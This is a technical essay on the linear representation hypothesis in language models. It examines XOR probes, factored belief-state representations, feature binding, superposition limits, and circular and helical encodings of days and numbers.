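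### Before or after normalisation

The answer also depends on where the researcher measures the activation. In GPT-2 and LLaMA, each layer's input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and rescaling each vector by its own length isn't an affine change. For example, the four points (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 2) are additive. Dividing each point by its length gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), (0.95, 0.32), (0.45, 0.89) and (0.83, 0.55), which have an interaction of (0.14, 0.05), about a third of the size of the first feature's effect.

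The distortion is much smaller when the features make up little of the vector's length. If all four points have a third coordinate of 10, the interaction after rescaling is only about 2 percent of the first feature's effect. Still, contributions that add exactly in the stream won't generally add exactly in the next layer's rescaled input, so anyone claiming that contributions add needs to specify which of the two they mean.

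### The 75 percent limit

Researchers rarely publish averages for the four cells, but they do publish the accuracy of probes, which can also reveal an interaction. They can train a linear probe to detect texts with exactly one of the two features, a combination called exclusive or (XOR). No linear probe can exceed 75 percent accuracy on this task if contributions add, the four cells are equally frequent, and texts scatter around their cell's average in the same way in all four.

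The probe computes a score w · h + c for each text and answers "yes" if the score is positive. With additive contributions, the average scores in the cells (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are

s, s + α, s + β, s + α + β

The correct answer is "yes" in the two middle cells of this list and "no" in the other two. The scores in each pair have the same total, 2s + α + β, so one pair must contain both the highest and the lowest of the four scores. If the correct answer for that pair is "no", the probe outputs "yes" at least as often in the highest-scoring cell, where that is wrong, as in either cell where it is right, because the scatter is the same everywhere. Its accuracies in the highest-scoring cell and in one of the "yes" cells therefore add up to at most 1. The other two accuracies are at most 1 each, so the average over the four cells is at most 3/4. If the correct answer for that pair is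 "yes", the same argument works with the lowest-scoring cell.

A probe for "at least one of the two" reaches the limit when there is little noise, because it misclassifies only the texts with both. If the cells aren't equally frequent, the limit is 1 minus the rarest cell's share of the texts, so it rises to 90 percent when that share is 10 percent. A score above the limit on new texts means that the contributions don't add or that the scatter differs between cells, but noise can lower the score even when the features interact, so a score below the limit doesn't establish addition.

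### Combinations nobody would expect

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in an online discussion that language models often represent the XOR of two features linearly, even when it has no obvious use. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, thought this absurd and ran experiments to disprove it. Marks used 1,500 statements placing a city in a country and 1,500 negated versions, putting "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks then recorded the activation of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters at each final full stop and trained probes on 80 percent of the data.

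On the other 20 percent, probes for XORs were always or almost always right, including the probe for "Alice" XOR "not". Marks then split the statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. After that, a linear probe could no longer detect "not" but could still detect its XOR with "Alice", and Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

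A statement and its negation could end up on different sides of the train-test split, so the training and test sets weren't independent. This flaw can't explain the high score for "Alice" XOR "not", because the two versions have the same speaker but only one contains "not". Their correct answers are therefore opposite, and a probe that had memorised one version would get the other wrong.

It could have helped with "not" XOR "true", which has the same value for a statement and its negation. "Chicago is in Madagascar" is false and has no "not", while "Chicago is not in Madagascar" is true and has one, so the XOR is 0 for both. Its value depends only on whether the city is in the country, which would be useful for a model to represent.

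Readers who tried the experiment on other models got weaker results. One put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each exceeded 90 percent accuracy, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75 percent at any layer, the most that additive contributions permit. Another tried Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and got past 75 percent only in the last layer at one point in its training. Both checks were quick and informal, and the first reader warned of low confidence, but they suggest that XORs aren't always readable.

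We also don't know how large the interactions in the Llama model were. A probe can detect an interaction that is large compared with the noise in some direction, even if it may be a tiny part of the activation. Marks's plots give a rough idea of the size. They show the activations along their principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" appeared in the first component and "Alice" in the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. The presence of the XOR refutes exact addition for these features, but a claim of approximate addition could still hold if it allowed a large enough remainder.

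The interaction may be a by-product. One commenter pointed out that an attention head's weights must add up to 1, so attending to "not" leaves less weight for "Alice", and each word's contribution depends slightly on the other. In another commenter's toy experiment, simple random networks produced a readable XOR when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained one. Marks repeated the main experiment on a copy of the Llama model with shuffled weights and concluded that chance alone was not the explanation. Marks tentatively favoured the idea that the probe pools weak signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with the XOR.

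### A third direction, and what it costs

A defender of the additive claim can reply that "Alice XOR not" is a third feature with its own direction. The activation is then a sum again, with three terms instead of two.

The reply is sometimes reasonable. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes language models from several families in which true and false statements differ along two directions. One points from false to true in all statements, while the other points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. If truth and polarity are the two features, the second direction is their interaction. In statements about cities, it is also the direction for "this city belongs to this country", which is a natural feature.

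However, relabelling the features doesn't remove the interaction here, although it did help in OthelloGPT, where the awkward feature "black" disappeared once Nanda and colleagues described the board in terms of ownership and turn. If a researcher takes "belongs" and "not" as the basic features, then truth, which has its own direction, becomes the interaction. The model seems to use separate directions for features that determine one another, so adding the contributions of any two leaves the sum incomplete.

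Rescuing the claim this way requires more features. Twenty binary features have 190 pairs. If every pair may have its own direction, the formula contains 211 vectors, including the offset, and has to predict the averages of 2²⁰ cells, about a million. It can still fail, because it implies, for example, that the interaction between "Alice" and "not" is the same whether or not the statement is a question. If a defender responds to a failure by adding features for triples, and then for larger groups, the total eventually reaches one vector per cell, and the formula can fit any averages.

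Commenters on Marks's post expected combinations of three or more features to be fainter, because accidental effects should weaken at each step and larger combinations are less useful. If they are right, a claim that allows pairs of features but no larger combinations could be both true and testable. It would still be much weaker than the claim that "not" has one contribution of its own.

### The same feature in another context

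The second factor in a four-cell test can be anything that varies between prompts, such as the topic, the speaker, or everything said earlier in a conversation. The interaction is then the difference between the vectors a feature contributes in the two contexts.

Interactions between features affect how well a probe works in new contexts. Suppose truth contributes 3 units along its own direction, and the interaction between truth and context contributes 1 unit along a perpendicular direction, with its sign reversed in the second context. Truth then contributes (3, 1) in the first context and (3, −1) in the second. The cosine between these vectors is 0.8, and a probe aligned with (3, 1) works in both contexts. If the interaction is as large as the main contribution, the vectors are (3, 3) and (3, −3), which are perpendicular, and a probe from the first context does no better than guessing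 in the second. Marks used this case to argue that if models represented all XORs as strongly as the basic features, probes should hardly ever work outside their training data. They often do, so most interactions with context are presumably smaller. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on statements by "Alice" also worked for "Bob", but one trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones.

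Conversations can change the readings along a direction much more drastically. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a statement the model represents as factual at the start of a conversation may be represented as non-factual by the end, or vice versa. This happens to statements relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic information mostly stays the same.

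If the label is "true in the real world", this is a large interaction between truth and context. But because the direction still classifies generic facts correctly, I suspect that it has not changed and that the model now gives some statements different values along it. A label such as "true according to this conversation" might make the contributions add again. To test this, a researcher would have to assign that label from the text alone, then compare truth's contribution early and late in the conversation.

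Some methods find a direction that separates reasoning from recall and hold it fixed while they train the model. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether such a direction persists through further training. Nabi recorded the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, at the end of 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. At the best layer, the direction from the average trivia activation to the average mathematics activation classified 99.75 percent of the prompts correctly, the same as a probe that could use all 1,024 dimensions.

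Nabi then ran the same prompts through a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The two groups were still perfectly separable, but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.453 (0.445 for directions taken from trained probes). This is a good reason not to reuse an old direction after further training.

This result is weaker evidence about addition. At the last layer, the average cosine between a prompt's activations before and after training was only about 0.49, which means that training changed much more than this one direction. If training had only rotated the whole space, every direction would have changed, but every sum would still hold. A classifier given only which words occurred in each prompt was also right 96 percent of the time, so the direction may well reflect the vocabulary of mathematics problems more than reasoning.

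### Predicting combinations from their parts

With dozens of features, nobody can fill every cell, so Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, predicted missing cells from the others. They used 2,458 sentences from dialogues with a virtual assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark has the labels location, theatre name and genre. The sentences contained 90 combinations of concepts, and they averaged the embeddings of the sentences that shared each combination.

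They then left out one combination at a time and found the set of concept vectors whose sums best fitted the other 89 averages. To predict the missing combination's embedding, they added up the vectors for its concepts. For comparison, they repeated everything 100 times with the concept lists shuffled among the embeddings. "Top five" in the table is how often the correct embedding was among the five closest to the prediction.

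| Model | Cosine, real | Cosine, shuffled | Top five, real | Top five, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBERT, a sentence-embedding model | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

All the differences between real and shuffled data were significant at the 1 percent level, which rules out the hypothesis that the concepts are unrelated to the embeddings. Interactions could still be large, because the sum can predict much better than a shuffled one even when they are. In the example at the start of this section, the predicted point (3, 2) and the observed point (3, 4) have a cosine of 0.94, as high as Llama's, although the interaction is twice as large as one of the contributions. Lee and colleagues make the general point that tests of this kind can reject a particular account of unstructured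 embeddings but can't show that the linear account is right.

Guo and colleagues also applied the test to BERT at several stages of training. Before training, the cosine was 0.988 for both real and shuffled data, presumably because all the embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction. A high cosine is therefore informative only when compared with the cosine for shuffled data. The untrained network's top-five score was 44 percent, the same as after a million training steps. Sentences about the same concepts share words, and a random network probably preserves enough of this overlap for a sum to match the right combination.

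Another reason for caution is that much of what the test detects in SBERT may be a sum over words. Guo and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, so at the input the result is close to an average of word vectors, which is additive by construction. The top-five score was 59 percent at the input, rose to 66 percent in the fourth layer and returned to 59 percent in the last. The cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78 in the last layer, which they interpreted as a decline in additivity, but the shuffled cosine falls more, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between the real data and the shuffled baseline widens.

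Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining errors are hard to interpret. An error could come from an interaction, from a concept missing from the list, or from overlapping labels, as when a theatre's name reveals its location. Researchers could make the test more informative by predicting the average of half the sentences in a cell from the average of the other half, which would show how much of the error is noise. They could also give some pairs of concepts their own vectors and check whether predictions for new combinations improve.

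The additive claim is about features of the text, not individual words, so expressions such as "hot dog" are a weaker objection than they seem. Adding the vectors for "hot" and "dog" doesn't give the right meaning, but the phrase can activate a feature for food without activating the one for animals.

### Who is on top of whom

Sentences about several things raise a different difficulty, known as the binding problem. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the activation is the vector for "duck" plus the vector for "capybara", it is the same when the capybara is perched on the duck. Similarly, adding the vectors for "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" gives the same result for "a red cube and a blue ball" as for "a blue cube and a red ball".

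A sum can distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck if each role has its own copy of the features. Let duck be (1, 0) and capybara be (0, 1). Suppose the network writes the animal on top into the first two of four coordinates and the animal underneath into the last two. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). Wattenberg and Viégas describe the general version, Ax + By, in which the matrices A and B mark the roles of x and y. It passes the four-cell test, because changing the animal on top has the same effect whichever animal is underneath. But "duck" now has a separate contribution for each role, so m animals and two roles give 2m features. Wattenberg and Viégas call the extra copies echo features, and suspect that an SAE would list them as if they were unrelated.

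There is some evidence for codes of this kind. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) treats representations as sums of fillers, such as particular nouns, each multiplied by a vector for its role, such as subject or object. If the role vectors are fixed, this is the same as giving each role its own matrix. Trained linear probes recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy from sentence embeddings and from a language model's activation at the full stop. The paper also constructs such probes directly from the filler-role decomposition. But the success of these probes doesn't rule out an interaction between subject and object.

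Transformers can also spread features over several tokens, so that the vector at "cube" carries "red" and the vector at "ball" carries "blue". Wattenberg and Viégas discuss earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt suggesting that models attach a kind of identification tag to tokens that belong together. Two tokens are bound if their tags are similar, but the tag may be an arbitrary vector that differs from text to text. It could occupy a fixed subspace and add perfectly to everything else, yet a test with labels such as "red" or "cube" would not find it.

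A network could instead multiply the two contents together, in which case their contributions would not add. The outer product xyᵀ has a separate entry for each ordered pair, so the four-cell test gives a nonzero interaction for "on top" and "underneath". A network could compress this product into an ordinary activation, but m possible features would then become m² possible combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that many of these combinations would be too rare to discover. "Inspiring" and "architecture" may each occur often enough for an SAE to learn them, while "inspiring architecture" does not. They found little evidence either way on whether language models multiply contents like this, but a code for pairs should need a different number of dimensions than a code for roles.

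## Separate subspaces against one joint representation

Researchers can test the additive claim against a joint representation by counting the dimensions a network uses. A joint representation has dimensions for combinations of features, so the total grows as a product over the features. If each feature instead has a few dimensions of its own, the total grows only as a sum.

### What each code predicts

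Suppose two hidden switches, each on or off, influence a text. To predict the next token well, a network has to work out from the text so far how likely each switch is to be on. Call these probabilities p and q. If the switches are independent given the text, their four combinations have the probabilities

pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two binary variables have four possible combinations of values. A joint code stores the probability of each combination. These four probabilities must add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A separate code needs only two dimensions, because it stores the probability that the first variable is 1 (p) along one axis and the probability that the second is 1 (q) along another.

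Only the separate code is additive. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the separate code moves by (0.6, 0) whatever q is. The joint code moves by (0.54, 0.06, −0.54, −0.06) if q is 0.9, and by (0.06, 0.54, −0.06, −0.54) if q is 0.1.

A joint code for N hidden factors, each described by d numbers, varies in dᴺ − 1 dimensions because its dᴺ numbers have a fixed total. A separate code varies in N(d − 1) dimensions because each factor's d numbers also have a fixed total. With three numbers per factor, five factors take up 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions in a joint code and 5 × 2 = 10 in a separate code. Ten factors take up 59,048 dimensions in a joint code and 20 in a separate code.

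The separate code loses no information when the factors are independent given the text, since p and q then determine all four joint probabilities. If the text shows that the switches are in the same position but not which one, the four probabilities are (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). If the text shows nothing about the switches, the probabilities are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The separate code represents both cases identically, because p and q are 0.5 in each.

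### Five hidden processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate both codes exactly. Five hidden processes running in parallel generate each sequence. Three are hidden Markov models of a type called Mess3, which jump at random between three hidden states and emit one of three symbols at each step. The other two, called Bloch Walks, emit one of four symbols. No finite set of hidden states reproduces a Bloch Walk, but three numbers are enough to track it.

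At each step, the five symbols together determine one token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a marker for the start of a sequence brings the vocabulary to 433. The network receives only the token's number, such as 347, with no indication that the token has parts.

The main networks followed the design of GPT-2, with four layers, 120 dimensions and sequences of eight tokens. Shai and colleagues made three predictions:

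1. The activations should vary in about 10 dimensions, not 242.
2. These dimensions should form five mutually orthogonal subspaces, one for each factor.
3. Both should hold even when the network has room for the joint code, and even when the separate code loses information.

Dimension here is the number of principal components needed to cover 95 percent of the activations' variance. By this measure, the joint code has 135 dimensions and the separate code has 10. The joint code's count is below its full 242 because some of those dimensions contribute very little variance. The network's activations had about 100 dimensions before training and settled at 11. A linear regression also recovered the correct probabilities for all five factors.

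A network with 120 dimensions could not have reached 135, so this result alone isn't evidence for separate subspaces over a joint representation. The wider networks are stronger evidence because, with up to 480 dimensions, they had room for the whole joint code and still used close to the number of dimensions predicted for separate subspaces. Longer sequences, of 33 and 101 tokens, made no meaningful difference.

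The result is also evidence against some codes between the two extremes. Coding two pairs of factors jointly and the fifth factor separately would have taken 8 + 8 + 2 = 18 dimensions. Coding all five separately, with extra terms for every pair, would have taken 50. However, the 95 percent threshold could miss such terms if they are weak. In Marks's experiment with "Alice" and "not", the interaction did not show up in the first five principal components, but a probe could detect it.

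Part of the result may arise because Shai and colleagues measured activations after the last block, where the tokens' log probabilities are a linear function of the activation, apart from a normalisation step. Since the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its log probability is a sum of five terms. Three of the processes have three symbols each, whose log probabilities vary in two dimensions up to a shared constant. The other two have four symbols each, whose log probabilities vary in three. Accurate predictions therefore need an additive code with about 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions, whatever the earlier layers do. The small variation in the rest of the activation is still informative, because that part could have held a joint code, but the middle layers would be a harder test.

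The embedding table, at the input of the network, also gives some evidence. After training, it had about 12 dimensions in appreciable use, and they grouped the tokens by their hidden symbols. It showed no such structure before training.

Features of language are rarely independent, so Shai and colleagues also linked the processes in a chain, where the symbols of earlier processes change how later ones behave. The separate code still loses no information, because each token reveals all five symbols. The network again settled at 10 dimensions. The additive claim can therefore hold for features that influence one another, as long as their remaining uncertainties are uncorrelated given the text so far.

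The tendency isn't unique to transformers, though it seems weaker elsewhere. A recurrent network with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them, and one with 64 used about 16.

### Finding one factor's subspace

A total of 11 dimensions doesn't show that each factor has its own subspace. To find one factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues fixed the symbols of the other four factors and ran the network on many sequences that differed only in that factor's symbols. They subtracted the average activation, which removes whatever the fixed factors contribute. They repeated this for many settings of the fixed factors, pooled the results and computed the principal components.

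The procedure also tests whether contributions add. If they do, changing the varied factor moves the activation within the same two dimensions in every setting of the other factors. In a joint code, the direction of movement depends on the other factors, as it did with the switches, and the movements pooled across settings can span up to 2 × 3⁴ = 162 dimensions.

For every factor, the first two components carried far more of the variance than the rest, although two factors needed four components to reach 95 percent. The component counts for the five factors added up to 14, while the pooled data for all factors needed 12. Before training, the sum was far larger than the pooled count. Shai and colleagues concluded that the subspaces had become approximately but not exactly orthogonal.

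Their comparison relies on a rule of linear algebra:

dim(A + B) = dim A + dim B − dim(A ∩ B)

A + B is the smallest subspace that contains both A and B, and A ∩ B is the part they share. The rule detects shared directions but not departures from a right angle. Two lines 60 degrees apart share no direction, so their dimensions add up to two, just as those of perpendicular lines do. The gap between 14 and 12 also doesn't prove that the factors share directions. A component may be necessary to reach 95 percent of one factor's variance but too weak to be among those that make up 95 percent of the pooled variance. The pooled count can therefore be lower even if the subspaces are orthogonal.

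A second measure, the subspace overlap, does depend on angles:

overlap(A, B) = (cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θₖ) / k

Here k is the dimension of the smaller subspace. θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in A and a direction in B, θ₂ is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. A floor and a wall share one line and are otherwise perpendicular, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Two lines 60 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.25.

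A low overlap means little without a baseline, because two random planes in a 120-dimensional space overlap by only 2/120 on average, or about 0.017. Shai and colleagues used untrained networks as their baseline, and the factors' subspaces overlapped substantially in those networks. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only between each factor's first two components.

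*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite. Levinson also trained a toy network on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks with 432 combined tokens, though with different parameters. Each set of two or three principal components that best displayed one process also separated the symbols of at least one other, and Levinson describes the processes as entangled along shared directions.

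Levinson's plots could still be consistent with Shai and colleagues' result. Principal components are the directions of greatest variance, so one component can mix several factors. For example, if two factors lie on perpendicular axes and vary equally, the diagonals between those axes are also principal components, and each diagonal reflects both factors. Levinson's plots also come from an early layer, while Shai and colleagues measured after the last one. Varying one factor at a time in Levinson's network would show whether the two results disagree.

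### When separate codes lose information

The third prediction concerns data for which a separate code isn't good enough. Shai and colleagues made such data by adding noise. They replaced each token with a random one with probability ε, and nothing in the data marked which tokens were real.

Noise that replaces whole tokens makes uncertainties about unrelated factors correlated. Suppose each token gives the positions of the two switches, all four combinations are equally likely at first, and noise replaces half of the tokens with one of the four at random. After the token "on, on", the probability that both switches are on is 0.625, and each other combination has probability 0.125. Each switch alone is on with probability 0.75, so if the switches were independent, both would be on with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. They are correlated because noise replaces both halves of the token or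 neither. If the first switch turned out to be off, the token would have to be noise, and it would give no information about the second.

Shai and colleagues trained networks at noise levels from 0 to 50 percent. At every level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 percent noise, they stayed close to the noise-free result. At 10 percent and above, they gradually spread into more dimensions, and the networks' predictions improved. Even at 50 percent, the distribution of variance was closer to the separate code's than to the joint code's.

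Shai and colleagues took the early collapse as evidence of an inductive bias, meaning that transformers tend towards separate codes even at the expense of accuracy. A simpler possible explanation is that networks usually learn first whatever improves predictions most, which in these data is probably each factor's own state. The correlations between factors matter less, so the network would learn them later even if it had no preference between codes. Training on data in which the correlations matter as much as the individual states could separate the two explanations. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Transformers learn factored representations* no longer mentions an inductive bias, and says only that networks gradually expand when noise or dependencies break the structure.

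The late expansion matters more to the additive claim than the early collapse, because the claim is about trained networks. Under heavy noise, the networks ended up with more dimensions than the separate code provides. If the extra dimensions hold interactions, the activation is a sum of five contributions only with a larger remainder. But they could also hold a new feature, such as how likely the last token is to be noise. The last layer might also need extra dimensions just because, with noise, a token's log probability is no longer a sum of five terms. Counting dimensions can't distinguish these cases, but testing the noisy networks for interactions could.

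Language models train for a long time on text full of correlated uncertainties. After "They met by the bank", the scene may be a river in the country or a business in town, so the setting and the sense of "bank" are uncertain but correlated. If language models behave like the noisy networks, they should eventually learn to represent such correlations where doing so helps prediction enough.

The predictions of Shai and colleagues would have been wrong if, with independent factors, a wide network had needed about 135 dimensions or the factors' subspaces had overlapped as much after training as before. They would also have been wrong if, with noise, the number of dimensions had gone straight to its final value without pausing near 10.

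The third prediction is the hardest to falsify, because Shai and colleagues didn't specify how long the pause must last. In the noise-free network, the count dropped below 10 early in training before it rose again. A noisy network that did the same and ended above 10 would pass through 10 on the way up, with or without a bias. A stricter test would fix the length of the pause in advance and require the five subspaces to be present during it.

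### From known factors to language models

Nobody knows what the hidden factors in a large language model are or how many there are, but language surely involves more than eight. A full joint code for just eight three-state factors needs 6,560 dimensions, more than the 4,096 of many models. The realistic alternative to a separate code is therefore a partly joint one, in which the model represents some groups of features jointly.

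A low dimension count wouldn't identify the features either. If the activations filled exactly 10 dimensions, there would be infinitely many ways to divide that space into five planes. Shai and colleagues could find the right planes only because they controlled the factors.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models with long strings of letters, each generated by one of 40 known hidden Markov models, and trained linear probes to read the probabilities of the hidden states. At the best layer, the probes explained between 83 and 99 percent of the variance. Each prompt came from a single process, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models represent multiple processes separately or jointly. Interleaving two independent processes in one prompt would test this without requiring knowledge of the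 model's own features.

Hidden factors in more natural text can be hard to detect. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while an artificial hidden variable slightly influenced its word choice. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring, and a small transformer trained on the text represented them in the right order around a circle. After Jerpelea removed the lingering effect of earlier states, however, the circle no longer appeared in the first two principal components of the states' average activations. A researcher who looked only at those components would have missed the planted variable. Jerpelea left the case of several planted factors to future work.

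Levinson searched for factors in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, without knowing any in advance. The method groups SAE entries whose directions lie close to a common subspace. It then checks whether the activations within each group form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as probabilities over a few hidden states would. The search produced 13 candidates, compared with three from random groupings, even under looser criteria for the random groupings.

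Levinson then asked whether a position inside the shape predicts the next token better than the best single SAE entry in the group. If not, the shape might only be ordinary features pieced together. Five of the 13 candidates passed in at least one of two sets of samples, and according to the reported scores, none of the three random groups did. One of the strongest candidates contained 26 SAE entries and had no clear meaning. Levinson suggests it may be one factor that is hard to name, or several overlapping distinctions that predict well together. The shape and the prediction test aren't enough to determine which, so Levinson calls for text whose hidden states are known.

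### When a proposed number of features is impossible

If every feature had to be exactly orthogonal to all the others, a space of 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 4,096 one-dimensional features or 2,048 two-dimensional ones. Finding more features than this would refute that version of the claim. Superposition allows more features because it doesn't require exact orthogonality, but the resulting interference still limits how many the space can hold.

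An activation can be a sum of features even if linear probes can't read all of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that features can also be readable without having orthogonal vectors. If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read them perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector. The two features are only 45 degrees apart, so a large overlap between subspaces doesn't refute the additive claim. But if all feature vectors and probes have lengths close to 1, accurate readings require different features to be nearly orthogonal.

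The k² in that work's bounds, where k is the largest number of features active at once, comes from the worst case. Random directions in d dimensions typically have dot products of about 1/√d. If the interference from all k features has the same sign, the total error in a reading is about k/√d, and keeping it small requires d to grow as k². Adding a threshold and a ReLU to the probe doesn't remove this requirement.

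A model can't represent m features, with up to k active at once, if it has fewer dimensions than the lower bound, which is a constant times (k²/log k) · log(m/k). The proof doesn't give a usable value for the constant, so only large shortfalls in dimensions are informative. The SAE that Levinson used has 16,384 entries, about 68 of them active per token. With k = 68, the formula gives about 6,000 before the constant. A model of the size Levinson used has roughly 4,000 dimensions, so the bound doesn't settle whether probes could read all the entries. For a million features with up to 500 active at once, the formula gives about 306,000, or 75 times the dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional model. That combination is impossible unless the constant is below about 1/75.

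All this assumes that every feature must be readable in every possible combination. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) requires only that readings succeed with high probability. Interference from different features then partly cancels, the total error is closer to √k/√d, and it is enough for the number of dimensions to be proportional to k · log m. For a million features with 500 active, that is about 6,900 dimensions instead of 306,000, again before multiplying by a constant. A language model may well work despite errors on combinations that rarely occur, so the weaker requirement is probably more realistic.

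The limit also depends on how the features are read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that this matters even for two features stored in one dimension. A researcher who claims that a representation cannot hold a given number of features therefore has to state how many can be active at once, what error is acceptable, whether rare failures count, and which decoders are allowed.

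## Features that are curved or coded by magnitude

Some features need more than one dimension, although the simplest estimates of how many features an activation can hold assume one each. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, small numbers along a helix, and positions in a line of text along a twisted curve. All three are compatible with the claim that embeddings are sums of features, although researchers often cite them as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers also often cite a code found in small recurrent networks, which distinguishes items by the lengths of vectors instead of their directions. This code is compatible with addition but contradicts the claim that features occupy separate subspaces.

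### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues call a reducible feature separable if its coordinates split into two groups that are independent, and a mixture if the two groups are never active together.

A feature can lie on a circle and still be reducible. Suppose the four seasons are equally common and sit at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each season lies on one of the two axes, so the feature is a mixture of two one-dimensional features. It is also separable, because its two coordinates are independent after a 45-degree rotation.

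Seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle can't be split in either way. Two perpendicular axes meet a circle in at most four points, so at least three days lie off both axes. The coordinates aren't independent either, because knowing one leaves at most two possible days.

Real activations scatter around such ideal positions, so Engels and colleagues also defined two indices that measure degrees of reducibility. The separability index is

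S(f) = min I(a; b)

I is the mutual information, which is zero if a and b are independent and grows with how much one reveals about the other. The minimum is over all rotations. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

In two dimensions, v and c define a straight line, and the index M is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any such line. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the band's half-width is a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. For the ideal seasons, S is 0 and M is 50 percent. For the ideal weekdays, S is 1.95 bits, and M is 29 percent because the band holds at most two of the seven days.

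Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE entries with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and measured both indices on planes through the reconstructed activations. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the product of S and 1 − M. The researchers had already picked out these three groups by eye, and another way of combining the indices ranked the months only 105th, so the indices narrow the search but don't replace inspection.

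The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, and the circle widened as that activity increased, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They combined each of the seven weekdays with seven durations to make 49 prompts, and each of the twelve months with twelve durations to make 144.

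| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the day's activation to a point on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than substituting the five components. When they tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended on the angle.

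The plane from Mistral's SAE group, found without the weekday prompts, worked nearly as well as a plane fitted to them. The measure of success was the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so lower is better. In layer 8, this difference was −2.01 for the SAE plane and −2.58 for the fitted one. In layer 6, the SAE plane reached −2.32, while the plane fitted in layer 8 had no effect.

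The circles are evidence only against the claim that every feature has a single direction. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They credit this distinction to discussions of an early version of their work, including a note by Anthropic interpretability researcher Chris Olah in the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. The issue's introduction compares its contents to a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

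A circle refutes even the narrower claim only if it is irreducible. Each point on a circle is the sum of two one-dimensional contributions, the cosine and the sine of its angle, but these are not unrelated features, because each nearly determines the other.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate curve in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They approximated the activation for a number a from 0 to 99 by

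helix(a) = C B(a)

B(a) lists the number a, followed by cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix with a column for each entry in the list. The first entry places the number on a line, and each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle, where its position repeats every T steps. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a point, so this circle encodes the last digit.

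The list has nine entries, but sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number, so the curve occupies at most eight dimensions.

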